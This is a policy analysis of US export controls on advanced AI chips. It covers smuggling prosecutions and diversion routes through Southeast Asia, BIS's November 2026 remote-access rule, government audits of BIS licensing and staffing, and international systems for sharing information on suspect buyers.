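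Before the teardown, nobody outside the scheme seems to have had all the facts. TSMC had the design and knew how many wafers Sophgo was ordering, but it didn't know where the finished chips went. BIS knew that Huawei wanted such chips but had no reason to see an unlisted company's orders with TSMC. Anyone who bought one of Huawei's processors in China could look inside it, but the discovery came from a commercial laboratory after the chips had been made, packaged and sold. Officials in Washington later put the number of dies at more than two million. If that is right, this failure involved more chips than all the smuggling cases described below combined, although each die was less powerful than Nvidia's best products.

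TSMC could have asked more questions about a little-known customer ordering a large AI chip. BIS made such scrutiny compulsory in January 2025 with its foundry due diligence rule, which requires foundries to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI processors unless a trusted designer or packaging company, or technical evidence, shows otherwise. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The options now depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

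### ALX Solutions, Los Angeles

In August 2025 federal agents in Los Angeles arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, two 28-year-old Chinese nationals who ran ALX Solutions, a small company in El Monte, California. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* alleges that they exported tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China without licences from October 2022 to July 2025. They founded the company shortly after BIS began to require those licences.

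The evidence came from records that different institutions held:

- **Export records** listed at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia. A freight forwarder arranges transport for other people's goods and has no obvious use for AI chips of its own.
- **Payment records** contained no money from any of those supposed customers. The payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024.
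- **A shipment in December 2024** carried a label for chips that needed no licence. Investigators found that the chips inside did need one.
- **The defendants' phones**, which agents seized in a search the week before the announcement, held messages about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia.

The US government had the export records from the beginning, because exporters have to file them. Each filing on its own described a sale to a country where the buyer was not obviously forbidden. The mismatch appeared only when someone compared the shipments with the payments, and there was a record of the January 2024 payment about 19 months before the arrests. The public account doesn't include the date when investigators first made this comparison. They may have suspected ALX early and spent a long time building a case, or noticed it only after the December shipment.

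### Earthmade Computer

The second Californian case is larger and follows a similar route. A federal grand jury indicted Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in the City of Industry, on 29 September 2026, and agents arrested him on 1 October. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that Lui used false paperwork to send servers worth more than $300 million to China through third countries.

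*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes the indictment, which alleges that in 2023 and 2024 Earthmade bought restricted servers, shipped them to Malaysia and Singapore, and had them re-exported from there. Earthmade allegedly submitted documents naming end users and destinations that the rules allowed. Between January and October 2024, it received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia.

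According to Kovar, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them sent to Kuala Lumpur. One of the alleged conspirators later told an official in Malaysia that the machines had gone on to a buyer in China. An official of a friendly government had therefore heard the most important fact in the case while the American paperwork still named an acceptable customer. The date of that conversation and what the official did with the information are not public. If Malaysia passed the information on quickly, the investigation may have begun that way.

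The banks also saw odd payments. Two shipping companies, which would normally earn money by moving goods, paid a computer dealer $176 million in ten months. As with ALX, the payments contradicted the export papers. The last payments in the indictment date from October 2024, nearly two years before the arrest.

In the same announcement, a senior FBI official also went further than Kovar's account, saying that Lui had sold the technology to "the Chinese government". The transaction Kovar describes ends with a buyer based in China, which could be a state body or a private company. The difference matters for judging what harm the sale did.

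### What suppliers and customs officers noticed

Suppliers sometimes see a suspicious order before anything ships. According to prosecutors, three people began planning in May 2023 to obtain servers in the names of companies in Thailand and send them to China. They tried to order 750 servers, 600 of them containing controlled chips, for about $170 million. The Daily Signal reports from the criminal complaint that Nvidia and the server maker Supermicro both tipped off federal law enforcement. By February 2024 the purchase had apparently failed. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* announced the case in March 2026, more than two years later, although the government already knew about the attempt.

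Supermicro has a very different role in another case from the same month. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company, as a defendant. Prosecutors say that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers and that the conspirators diverted at least $510 million worth to China in April and May 2025 alone. Kovar reports that the servers went through Taiwan to another company, which repackaged them. A supplier's compliance department can be a good source of warnings, but a poor one when it would have to warn about senior colleagues.

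On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to this case. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the group worked partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and its customers.

Megaspeed had also bought chips from Nvidia itself. Five days before the new indictment, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about those sales and his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang told the chairman, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and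 was strengthening its safeguards.

Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, acknowledged for the first time that chips are smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). His admission doesn't include a quantity or establish what Nvidia knew at the time of any particular sale. Nvidia generally knows who first bought its chips, but many of them reach their final owner through server makers and resellers.

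Customs officers can stop smuggled chips before they reach the buyer, which an indictment two years later cannot do. In October 2026 Malaysia announced that it had intercepted servers with AI chips worth $12.2 million. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the servers were travelling from one Asian country to another, falsely declared as electric components. Under pressure from Washington, Malaysia had begun requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025.

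### How much gets through

The dollar figures in these cases measure different things:

| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About $2.5 billion | Servers that an intermediary bought in the Supermicro case | Justice Department |
| At least $510 million | The part of those servers allegedly diverted in April and May 2025 | Justice Department |
| More than $300 million | Servers that Earthmade allegedly smuggled in 2023 and 2024 | Justice Department |
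| About $170 million | An order through Thailand that fell apart | The Daily Signal |
| $12.2 million | One shipment that Malaysia intercepted | Fortune |

These figures can't be meaningfully added together, because the Thai order led to no deliveries and the $510 million is part of the $2.5 billion. Seizures are a separate category. In Operation Gatekeeper, the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash, and a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The guilty pleas make this the most firmly established of the American smuggling cases, but the amount seized includes only what agents caught.

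A few people have tried to estimate the whole smuggling trade. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a paper on checking chip locations by mobile network, cites $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in the three months to July 2025. The *Financial Times* had published an estimate of that size that July, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew about the deals. This method counts transactions that left some documentary trace, so it tends to give a minimum.

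The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because deriving a national total from scattered reports took considerable judgement.

In the Earthmade case, 27 servers cost $7.6 million, or about $280,000 each. If a server holds eight chips, which is a common design, 140,000 chips would fill 17,500 servers worth about $4.9 billion. That is close to the newspaper figure, which works out at $4 billion a year, but the two numbers refer to different years, and the top of the think tank's range is more than ten times the bottom. An annual trade of several billion dollars is therefore plausible, but the true figure could be much smaller or larger.

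In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors allege that one network moved at least $510 million worth of servers in a few weeks of April and May 2025. That would be around half of the $1 billion estimated for the whole market over the three months to July. It seems more likely that the estimate missed some of the trade than that one network was so dominant, since the reporters had no access to the evidence that prosecutors later collected.

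None of this shows what share of smuggling goes undetected. Suppose prosecutors uncover $300 million of smuggling in a given year. The total is $600 million if they find half of all smuggling and $3 billion if they find a tenth, and the indictments would look the same in both cases. A rise in the number of cases is just as ambiguous, because it could mean more smuggling, more investigators or better tips.

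The cases that reach court overrepresent the schemes American prosecutors find easiest to pursue, which involve an American exporter, American bank records or a supplier who calls the FBI. Prosecutors see much less of sales between two foreign companies. In the TSMC case, an outside laboratory happened to examine a chip and found a very large breach that enforcement had missed. Random inspections of data centres, or technical checks of where chips are, would reveal more about the share of violations that goes undetected than more indictments would.

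Court cases also lag behind the smuggling itself. The charges announced in 2025 and 2026 concern events between 2022 and 2025, and Rajaraman and colleagues note that investigators reconstructed the diversions from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. Smuggling may have changed a great deal since. Maximum sentences of ten or twenty years are meant to deter people from smuggling, but prosecutions don't show how many were deterred.

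### The November 2026 rule

A Chinese company that can't import enough chips may be able to rent them in another country and use them over the internet, without smuggling. The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought into force on 19 November 2026 addresses this remote access and the countries through which smuggled chips have travelled. It is meant to stop remote computing in third countries from undermining the existing restrictions, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. According to the same press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for an issuing agency to disclose.

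The licence requirement for remote access applies worldwide. It depends on what the seller knows and on how much computing power the data centre provides to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. That is far too few to train a leading AI model, but plenty for many other purposes.

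BIS anticipated several ways the trade might shift again. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so splitting customers among linked sites doesn't avoid the threshold. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips and someone then re-exports the equipment, transfers it or changes its use. Putting American chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the requirement, because the rule has no de minimis threshold.

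Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS also makes claims about the legality of earlier arrangements that Morrison Foerster considers contestable. These claims could lead to disputes because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, then took eighteen months to replace it, leaving companies unsure which parts still applied.

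The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. BIS cites the risk of diversion. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand appear in the cases above. Indonesia and Brazil don't, so BIS may have intelligence about them or may expect diversion to move there next. Taiwan is not among the five, although the servers in the Supermicro case allegedly passed through it.

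Under the change, an official must approve chip shipments to Malaysia before they leave, unless the buyer is exempt. Previously, it was largely up to the exporter to decide whether the buyer was genuine, and in the Earthmade case the exporter was allegedly the smuggler. But an official is no better able than a supplier to spot a false end-user certificate from the document alone. Unless the licensing officer can compare it with payment records, Malaysian customs data or intelligence about the buyer, the application may only get the false paperwork to the government sooner.

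## Audits of how American agencies license, list and share intelligence

Two groups have examined how well American officials share what they know about foreign buyers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed BIS's staffing and licensing in 2025. Senate subcommittee staff reviewed BIS's enforcement in 2024.

### One licence application, day by day

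If a Californian dealer applies to BIS for a licence to send AI servers to a data centre in Malaysia, BIS follows the procedure in its *Part 750* (text current on 1 March 2026). In the first nine days, BIS staff check that the dealer has classified the servers correctly and ask for any missing documents. They also consider how reliable each party is and review "any available intelligence information". They can then approve the application, tell the dealer that they intend to refuse it, or refer it to other departments.

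Defense, State and Energy may review any application, though each can tell BIS that it doesn't need to see certain types. Energy is mainly interested in nuclear items, so Defense and State would probably take the lead on AI servers. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial, and it must cite a legal basis if it recommends denial. If a department doesn't reply in time, BIS treats it as having no objection.

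When the departments disagree, the application moves up through these stages:

| Stage | Who decides | Days to decide | Days to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First processing | BIS | 9 | – |
| Review | Defense, State and Energy each make a recommendation | 30 | – |
| Operating Committee | The chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints | 14 | 5 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 5 |
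| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote of the Secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy | 11 | 5 |
| President | The President | No limit | – |

The limits before the President's stage add up to 90 days, the maximum for the whole process. The wait can be much longer, though, because the clock stops while BIS waits for the dealer's answers, checks the buyer on site, seeks assurances from the Malaysian government or consults other countries. On its web page *Operating Committee (OC)*, BIS also promises decisions within the 14 days only "on average".

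Commerce has the most influence at the Operating Committee, where the chair listens to the other departments and then decides alone. Those departments can outvote Commerce on appeal, but an appeal to the Advisory Committee needs an official of Senate-confirmed rank. An appeal to the Review Board needs the head of the department, and a Secretary of Defense is unlikely to bring one over a single shipment of servers.

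The CIA's non-proliferation centre has a non-voting seat on the Operating Committee, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). But the committee takes up an application only when the departments disagree. If none of them objects, any intelligence about the buyer has to come from BIS's own search or from the intelligence offices at Defense, State and Energy.

### What the reviewers can see

BIS writes confidential Bona Fides Information Reports on some foreign buyers, which assess the risk that a buyer will divert goods. Even if BIS has written one on the Malaysian data centre, an official at the Energy Department could review the application without knowing that the report exists.

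GAO traced this to the computer systems. BIS processes applications in its own unclassified system and refers them to the other departments through a classified one that Defense runs. It keeps the reports on buyers on a separate secret-level website. Only a limited number of people at Defense and Energy have access to that site, and getting access for more takes time.

Some officials told GAO that they had recommended denying an application just to start the dispute process, in which BIS has to share more of what it knows. This wastes everyone's time and delays an exporter who may have done nothing wrong. It also makes the number of disputes a poor measure of how often the departments disagree about policy.

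BIS accepted that no single system holds everything the reviewers need. It suggested that its system could pass documents into the one Defense runs, but said Defense was responsible for adding new sharing functions to that system. Defense officials replied that their system was supposed to be the official database for all the departments and that BIS didn't use it that way.

A second complaint concerned licence conditions, such as a ban on passing certain technology to China. Defense said BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five. It said the conditions on three of these repeated promises the exporter had already made, and those on the other two concerned items or uses that weren't part of the deal. BIS relied on a memorandum it had sent the other departments in 2014, but Defense denied that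 the memorandum allowed BIS to act alone.

Seven licences are very few when BIS handles tens of thousands of applications a year, and BIS may have been right that these conditions were redundant. However, Defense officials discovered the changes by chance, when they looked up old licences as precedents for new ones, so there may be more. Conditions also often persuade a sceptical department to accept a licence. If Defense can't rely on BIS to keep them, it has a reason to recommend denial instead. BIS told GAO that since 2023 it had referred such disagreements to dispute resolution, but that would not have helped here, because BIS dropped the conditions after the dispute process had finished.

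GAO's auditors worked from February 2024 to June 2025. They interviewed officials at the four departments, read their procedures and compared them with federal standards for internal control. Their review is therefore good evidence that officials lacked easy access to relevant information. It doesn't show how many harmful exports resulted, because the auditors did not reassess individual applications.

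### One proposed listing

Suppose a Defense analyst discovers that the Malaysian buyer is a front for a listed Chinese company. Refusing a licence would affect one shipment, but putting the buyer on the Entity List would warn every exporter and could require licences for goods that otherwise need none for Malaysia.

The decision belongs to the End-User Review Committee, which consists of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, "where appropriate", the Treasury. Its rules are in BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, which CustomsMobile reprints with the same text for 6 August 2026. Any member can propose a listing to the chair, who comes from Commerce and circulates the proposal to the others. The members must vote within 30 days unless they all agree to wait.

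Adding a name takes a majority vote, which means three votes if the Treasury isn't taking part. A department that loses the vote can appeal to the Advisory Committee, the Review Board and finally the President, as with a licence. Once the decision is final, BIS can publish the new entry without further review.

The committee must vote unanimously to remove a company from the list or change its entry, even to make the entry stricter, so a single department can block either. All the members would have to agree, for instance, to replace the lenient "uniquely required" test in SMIC's entry. The bodies that hear appeals can override a department's veto by majority vote. A listed company may ask to be removed, but if the committee refuses, the company can't use BIS's ordinary appeals procedure.

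The same committee uses the opposite voting rules for the register of pre-approved buyers. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, admission must be unanimous and a majority can remove a company. Both sets of rules make it easier to restrict a company than to loosen restrictions on it. But the committee votes only after a department proposes a change, and AMEC, the Chinese toolmaker, stayed on the register until December 2024, although three votes could have removed it much earlier.

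They also limit only part of the delay in listing. The 30 days begin when the chair circulates a proposal, and the committee's rules set no deadline for circulating one or for publishing the result. The committee is supposed to look for new affiliates when it reviews the whole list, which BIS says it does once a year. A front company that operates for nine months could open and close between two reviews.

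No intelligence agency has a seat on the committee, so one that learns about a front company has to persuade a member to propose listing it. The agency may hesitate, because a public listing alerts the front that it has been identified. The committee can instead use an "is informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs a licence. This reveals less, but exporters who don't receive a letter can go on selling to the front in good faith.

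### More work for the same number of licensing staff

GAO also compared BIS's staff with its workload. The number of funded positions, including vacancies, rose from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024:

| Part of BIS | 2013 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Export Administration, which handles licences and writes rules | 217 | 218 |
| Export Enforcement | 171 | 247 |
| Office created in 2022 to protect US communications technology | 0 | 104 |
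| Other management and policy staff | 15 | 16 |

More than half of the new positions went to an office that deals with foreign technology inside the United States, such as Chinese software in cars, and not with export controls. Export Administration gained one position in eleven years, while the number of licence applications BIS processed rose from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023. Applications per Export Administration position rose from about 114 to about 174, although many of these employees do other work. Additions to the Entity List rose faster, from 185 a year to 465.

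These figures help reconcile two accounts of BIS's budget. GAO calculated that the budget had grown by 52% since 2013 after inflation, while the Senate staff wrote that funding for BIS's core export control work had been essentially flat since 2010. The two studies start in different years, but their accounts probably differ mainly because GAO's total includes the new office.

BIS could not show how many people it needed. It had last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016, for the years 2018 to 2022, and GAO found no mention of the plan in budget requests after 2017. By the time the auditors asked about it, the employees who had worked on it had left. BIS officials said unpredictable budgets discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead. They produced a workload assessment in March 2024, which they said used a staffing model, but they didn't give GAO the model.

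GAO recommended that Commerce make a long-term workforce plan, give the other departments access to all relevant information on each application, consult them before changing their conditions, and agree on clearer written guidance on conditions. Commerce accepted all four recommendations. State, Defense and Energy did not comment.

### Overseas checks and old computers

The other investigation began in September 2023, when Senate staff asked why American chips kept turning up in Russian weapons. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) is a majority staff report, written by chairman Richard Blumenthal's Democratic staff, and doesn't represent the views of the Republican members. It calls BIS's technology "laughable" and its budget a "shoestring". The report's figures deserve more weight than these descriptions because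 most of them come from BIS's own letters and briefings, though a bureau that wants more money has a reason to stress what it lacks.

BIS's annual budget was $191 million. In June 2024 it had 11 export control officers abroad, in Germany, Finland, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, India, China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore, plus an analyst in Canada. These officers visit buyers to check that they are genuine and still have the goods. Of the five countries for which the November 2026 rule requires licences, only Singapore had an officer, although an officer's area can include neighbouring countries.

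BIS sends two agents from the United States to countries that no officer covers, and they typically carry out 25 to 30 checks in a week. A given country received such a visit only every two or three years, so a buyer who passed one check could expect not to be checked again for a long time.

BIS made 1,304 checks related to Russian diversion in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Only five were in Armenia and none were in Georgia. Yet the subcommittee had found that exports from four American chipmakers to Armenia were nearly 12 times higher in 2023 than in 2021. If BIS spread the Russia-related checks evenly across the two years, they made up about 650 of the 1,509 checks that GAO reports for 2023, leaving fewer than 900 for China and the rest of the world.

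In about a quarter of all checks, BIS either finds a violation or can't find the buyer or the goods. BIS tends to visit buyers it already has doubts about, so this rate can't be applied to all foreign buyers. But with a rate this high, BIS would probably find more violations if it made more visits.

Senate staff also viewed BIS's computer systems, whose core dates from 2006. Licensing officers could search for only one company at a time, and some searches needed an exact match, so typing "Inc." could miss a company on file as "Incorporated". This made the system badly suited to finding front companies that change their names slightly. Investigators couldn't search the text inside documents in their files. BIS officials estimated that modernisation would cost $100 million. According to GAO, BIS's 2025 budget request included $3.5 million to begin it.

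The staff blamed some of the problems on causes other than a lack of money. BIS has the power to tell chip companies what their compliance programmes must contain, but it let the companies decide. From October 2021 to May 2024, it reviewed only four such programmes in the semiconductor industry. The staff also thought that BIS was too slow to impose large fines and too reluctant to accuse companies of "knowing" violations, a term that in the regulations includes deliberately ignoring warning signs.

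BIS officials answered that voluntary cooperation works better than detailed rules, partly because a manufacturer and a distributor need different safeguards. The tip-offs from Nvidia and Supermicro about the Thai order partly support this view. But a company can have good relations with BIS and still fail to look closely at its distributors. None of the four chipmakers in the inquiry fully followed BIS's own list of best practices.

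The report recommended more money for BIS, higher fines, more charges for knowing violations, compulsory elements in compliance programmes, and regular outside reviews of those programmes. Its evidence about diversion comes mostly from ordinary chips that distributors sell in huge numbers, so it can't show how many AI servers are diverted. Its findings about officers and computers apply to both ordinary chips and AI servers, because BIS handles both.

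### Money and delays since 2025

In 2025, BIS did not get the funding increase that the Senate staff wanted. Congress kept its budget at the 2024 level, and in March the White House budget office withheld $20 million of emergency money, or 10.5% of the bureau's budget. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reports that Democratic senators called the decision "illegal and reckless" and that the Republican chair of the Appropriations Committee joined her Democratic counterpart in challenging the administration's authority to make it.

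BIS's outlook for 2027 is better. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists BIS among the agencies in which the committee proposes "targeted investments", though Congress has yet to approve the money. GAO's staffing figures end in 2024, before BIS took on licences for chips bound for Malaysia and the other four countries.

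Exporters complained of a licensing backlog during 2026. The commentary *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) reports a quick survey of members of the US-China Business Council, a trade group. Many described long waits for licences, and 82% of the firms with delayed applications said a Chinese or other foreign supplier was ready to take the order.

If the companies are right, some of these delays lose American companies sales without denying China anything, which is the foreign availability problem again. But the companies have an interest in saying so, and a foreign supplier who is ready to sell may not offer the same quality. The survey measures complaints, so it can't show how many applications were waiting or how many of the waits were BIS's fault. An answer might be slow because too few officials are working on the case, because they are checking a doubtful buyer,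 or because someone senior doesn't want a decision yet.

Senators from both parties proposed a bill in June 2026 to reform BIS's licensing, partly by setting up technical advisory committees (Bennet (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*). CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* found that BIS's fines were rising, as the Senate staff had wanted, but that government training and outreach had slowed. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also describes the Commerce Department as engaging less with industry. Higher fines give companies a stronger reason to look for suspicious buyers, but small exporters may need help to recognise them.

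### Why the lists name different companies

Several American departments publish lists of foreign companies, and the lists have different effects:

| List | Department | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce | Exporters need a licence to send the company specified items |
| Military End User List | Commerce | Exporters need a licence to send it certain items with military uses |
| Specially Designated Nationals List | Treasury | Americans must freeze its assets and stop dealing with it |
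| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List | Treasury | Americans may not buy its publicly traded securities |
| Chinese Military Companies List | Defense | The Pentagon may not sign contracts with it (since 30 June 2026) |

Many of the differences are sensible. A bank that moves money for smugglers buys few chips, so freezing its assets hurts it much more than an export control would. A small trading company in Kuala Lumpur has no publicly traded shares and doesn't sell to the Pentagon, so neither the securities list nor the Defense list would affect it. Freezing assets is too drastic for some targets. If the Treasury froze the assets of a large chip factory, customers around the world who buy ordinary chips there would suffer too.

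Other differences are harder to defend. In January 2025 the Pentagon named the memory maker CXMT as a Chinese military company, but Commerce had left it off the Entity List. That list is for companies that threaten American national security or foreign policy, and BIS (2008) widened the grounds for listing. A company with military ties would seem to qualify. Commerce could argue that the countrywide controls already covered the most sensitive equipment and that a listing would cost American toolmakers legitimate sales, but that argument is about costs and has little to do with the purposes of the two lists.

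A mismatch between the Defense and Commerce lists is most worrying when one department never saw the other's evidence. If both looked at the same facts and reached different conclusions, they have at least made a choice, which a member of the End-User Review Committee can challenge. Outsiders can find mismatches by comparing the names on the published lists, but the lists don't show whether the departments saw the same evidence, so outsiders can't tell which mismatches are mistakes.

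### Who wrote the November 2026 rule

The Treasury has a small formal role in chip controls. It isn't among the departments entitled to review every licence application, and it sits on the End-User Review Committee only for some cases. But the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's foreign policy staff, directed and wrote the November 2026 rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's statement of 15 November. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* had earlier reported that a small group was working on the rule.

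The statement came after a public quarrel about Megaspeed, the Singapore company that now features in the Supermicro case. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to it. According to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), President Trump acknowledged the tension between the departments, said he understood both sides, and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

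If that explanation is correct, Commerce delayed because it was weighing a control against a diplomatic truce, not because it lacked information or staff. No deadline in the committee rules could have forced it to act before someone made a formal proposal. The President also has the final say in both licensing and listing, so officials have good reason to guess what the President wants before they start a dispute.

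BIS's statement is strong evidence of who controlled this rule, but weaker evidence of a lasting change. BIS may have been distancing itself from a policy its leaders disliked, and it issued the rule under its own legal authority and still processes the licences. GAO addressed its recommendations to Commerce, and the Senate staff addressed theirs to Congress and BIS. But if the Treasury and the White House keep making the main decisions about chips, better planning and computers at BIS will help officials apply the rules but won't speed up those decisions.

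## Existing systems and proposals for sharing information

Officials who are ready to stop a shipment still need to know what is wrong with it. That information is spread across several institutions, each with its own rules about whom it may tell.

### One shipment, three countries

In this invented example, a Californian dealer sells 50 servers, each with eight AI chips, to a distributor in South Korea. The distributor resells them to a Kuala Lumpur trading company secretly owned by a Chinese group on the Entity List. A year earlier, the South Korean government refused another distributor a licence to sell similar servers to the same trading company. Two weeks after the shipment reaches Malaysia, the trading company repacks it and sends it to China as electrical components.

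| Fact | Who knows it | Whom they may tell | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer's Chinese owner | A US intelligence agency | Officials in Washington with security clearances; other governments only if the agency agrees | The information could expose its source |
| The earlier refusal | South Korea's trade ministry | Governments that have an agreement with Seoul covering such goods | No agreement may cover AI servers |
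| The customs records | The customs services of all three countries, each for its own border | Usually another customs service that asks about a particular case | Nobody asks without a reason to be suspicious |
| The final location | The smugglers and their customer, and perhaps the company that designed the chips | BIS, in the chip designer's case | The designer knows only if the chips report to it |

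BIS needs only one or two of these facts before it approves the sale. The owner's identity would be enough to refuse it, and the earlier refusal would be a good reason to ask who the owner is. The Malaysian records and the final location become available later. They can help officials find the smugglers or list the trading company, but by then the chips are probably in China. Malaysian customs officers have the last chance to intercept the servers, but the form they see shows only electrical components.

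Even US agencies don't fully share information with each other. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can all see a dealer's export filing. But GAO found that the departments reviewing a licence application often can't see what BIS knows about the buyer.

### Denial notifications and no-undercut rules

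The oldest way to share such information across borders is the denial notification. A government that refuses a licence notifies its partners so that they don't unknowingly approve the same sale. The notification includes the decision but not the evidence behind it, which protects intelligence sources and most of the applicant's business secrets.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 governments that coordinates controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods, requires members to report transfers or refusals of certain dual-use items. Under its 1996 founding text, a refusal by one member doesn't oblige the others to refuse, but a member that approves an "essentially identical" sale within three years of the refusal has to tell the others within 60 days, and preferably within 30. If South Korea refuses a sale in March and Japan approves it on 1 June, Japan has until 31 July to report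 the approval. The goods may have arrived by then, so the rule can't stop the sale, although it can embarrass Japan.

Under a no-undercut rule, a government consults any government that has refused a sale before approving essentially the same one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (which covers chemical and biological weapons) and the Missile Technology Control Regime expect their members to do this. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation makes it a legal duty. A member state must check for earlier refusals by other members, consult any state that issued one, and explain its decision to the other members if it approves the sale anyway. Even in the EU, the country handling the application makes the final decision.

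Governments keep these exchanges confidential, so outsiders can't count the sales the exchanges have prevented. Some evidence suggests that members don't always follow the rules. In 2002, Congress's auditors found that the United States had failed to report 27 refusals involving goods that the Australia Group covers. The United States has one of the largest licensing bureaucracies in the world, so other members have probably failed to report refusals too.

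The Wassenaar system works poorly for AI chips. Its members never adopted the American controls on these chips, so they have no general duty to report refusals under them. Russia is a member and receives any report sent to the whole group, while Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan are not members and receive nothing. A buyer can also order a slightly different server through a new company, which makes it harder to call the sale "essentially identical" to one already refused. If the second country doesn't require a licence, its officials have no application to compare with the refusal.

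A smaller network of governments that control chips could solve the membership problem, but its members would still have to interpret each other's refusals. BIS may refuse a sale because American policy is against all such exports to China. A Dutch official who needs a specific concern about the customer would learn little from that refusal. If governments stated in each notification whether they distrusted the buyer or were applying a policy towards the whole country, the recipient would know whether to investigate.

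### Networks of investigators

Investigators can share more than licensing officers can because they usually work on a particular suspect. In February 2023, the US Justice Department and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) launched the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to stop hostile governments from acquiring sensitive technology. Mondaq's *Departments of Justice and Commerce Launch Disruptive Technology Strike Force* reports that it began with staff from 14 federal prosecutors' offices in 12 metropolitan regions, supported by investigators from the Department of Homeland Security. A 2024 speech published by BIS describes agents, analysts and prosecutors working together in 17 locations.

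In the Strike Force, a prosecutor can tell an agent early on what evidence a court will need, and an analyst can search trade data for the suspect's other shipments. The Strike Force announced 14 cases in its first year, some involving Russia or Iran. That is a respectable number, although the agencies might have brought several of these cases without it.

The US links with Japan and South Korea grew out of a meeting of the three countries' leaders at Camp David in August 2023. In April 2024 their enforcement agencies formed the Disruptive Technology Protection Network. According to the US Department of Justice's *Readout of Disruptive Technology Protection Network Summit*, the members signed two memoranda of intent on cooperation and information sharing. Japan's delegation came from its police, trade ministry and customs bureau, and South Korea's included prosecutors and customs officials.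 These are the right people to follow the shipment in the example above, at least as far as South Korea. The readout describes case studies and plans but no joint investigation.

The officials who write rules and issue licences have a separate channel. GCA Korea's *The first meeting to enhance export control cooperation* records that the three countries' export control authorities met in Tokyo in February 2024. If the enforcement network discovers a front company, somebody still has to tell the licensing officials, who may belong to a different ministry.

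The network was still active in November 2024, when South Korea's presidential office discussed new initiatives for it at a meeting on technology leaks. Korea Pro's *South Korea launches joint task force to stop tech leaks* (2024) reports that Seoul was also setting up a joint investigation team for industrial espionage. The meeting was mainly about the theft of South Korean technology, while Washington also wants help with American chips that pass through other countries. Both governments gain from sharing information about Chinese buyers, but they may prioritize different cases.

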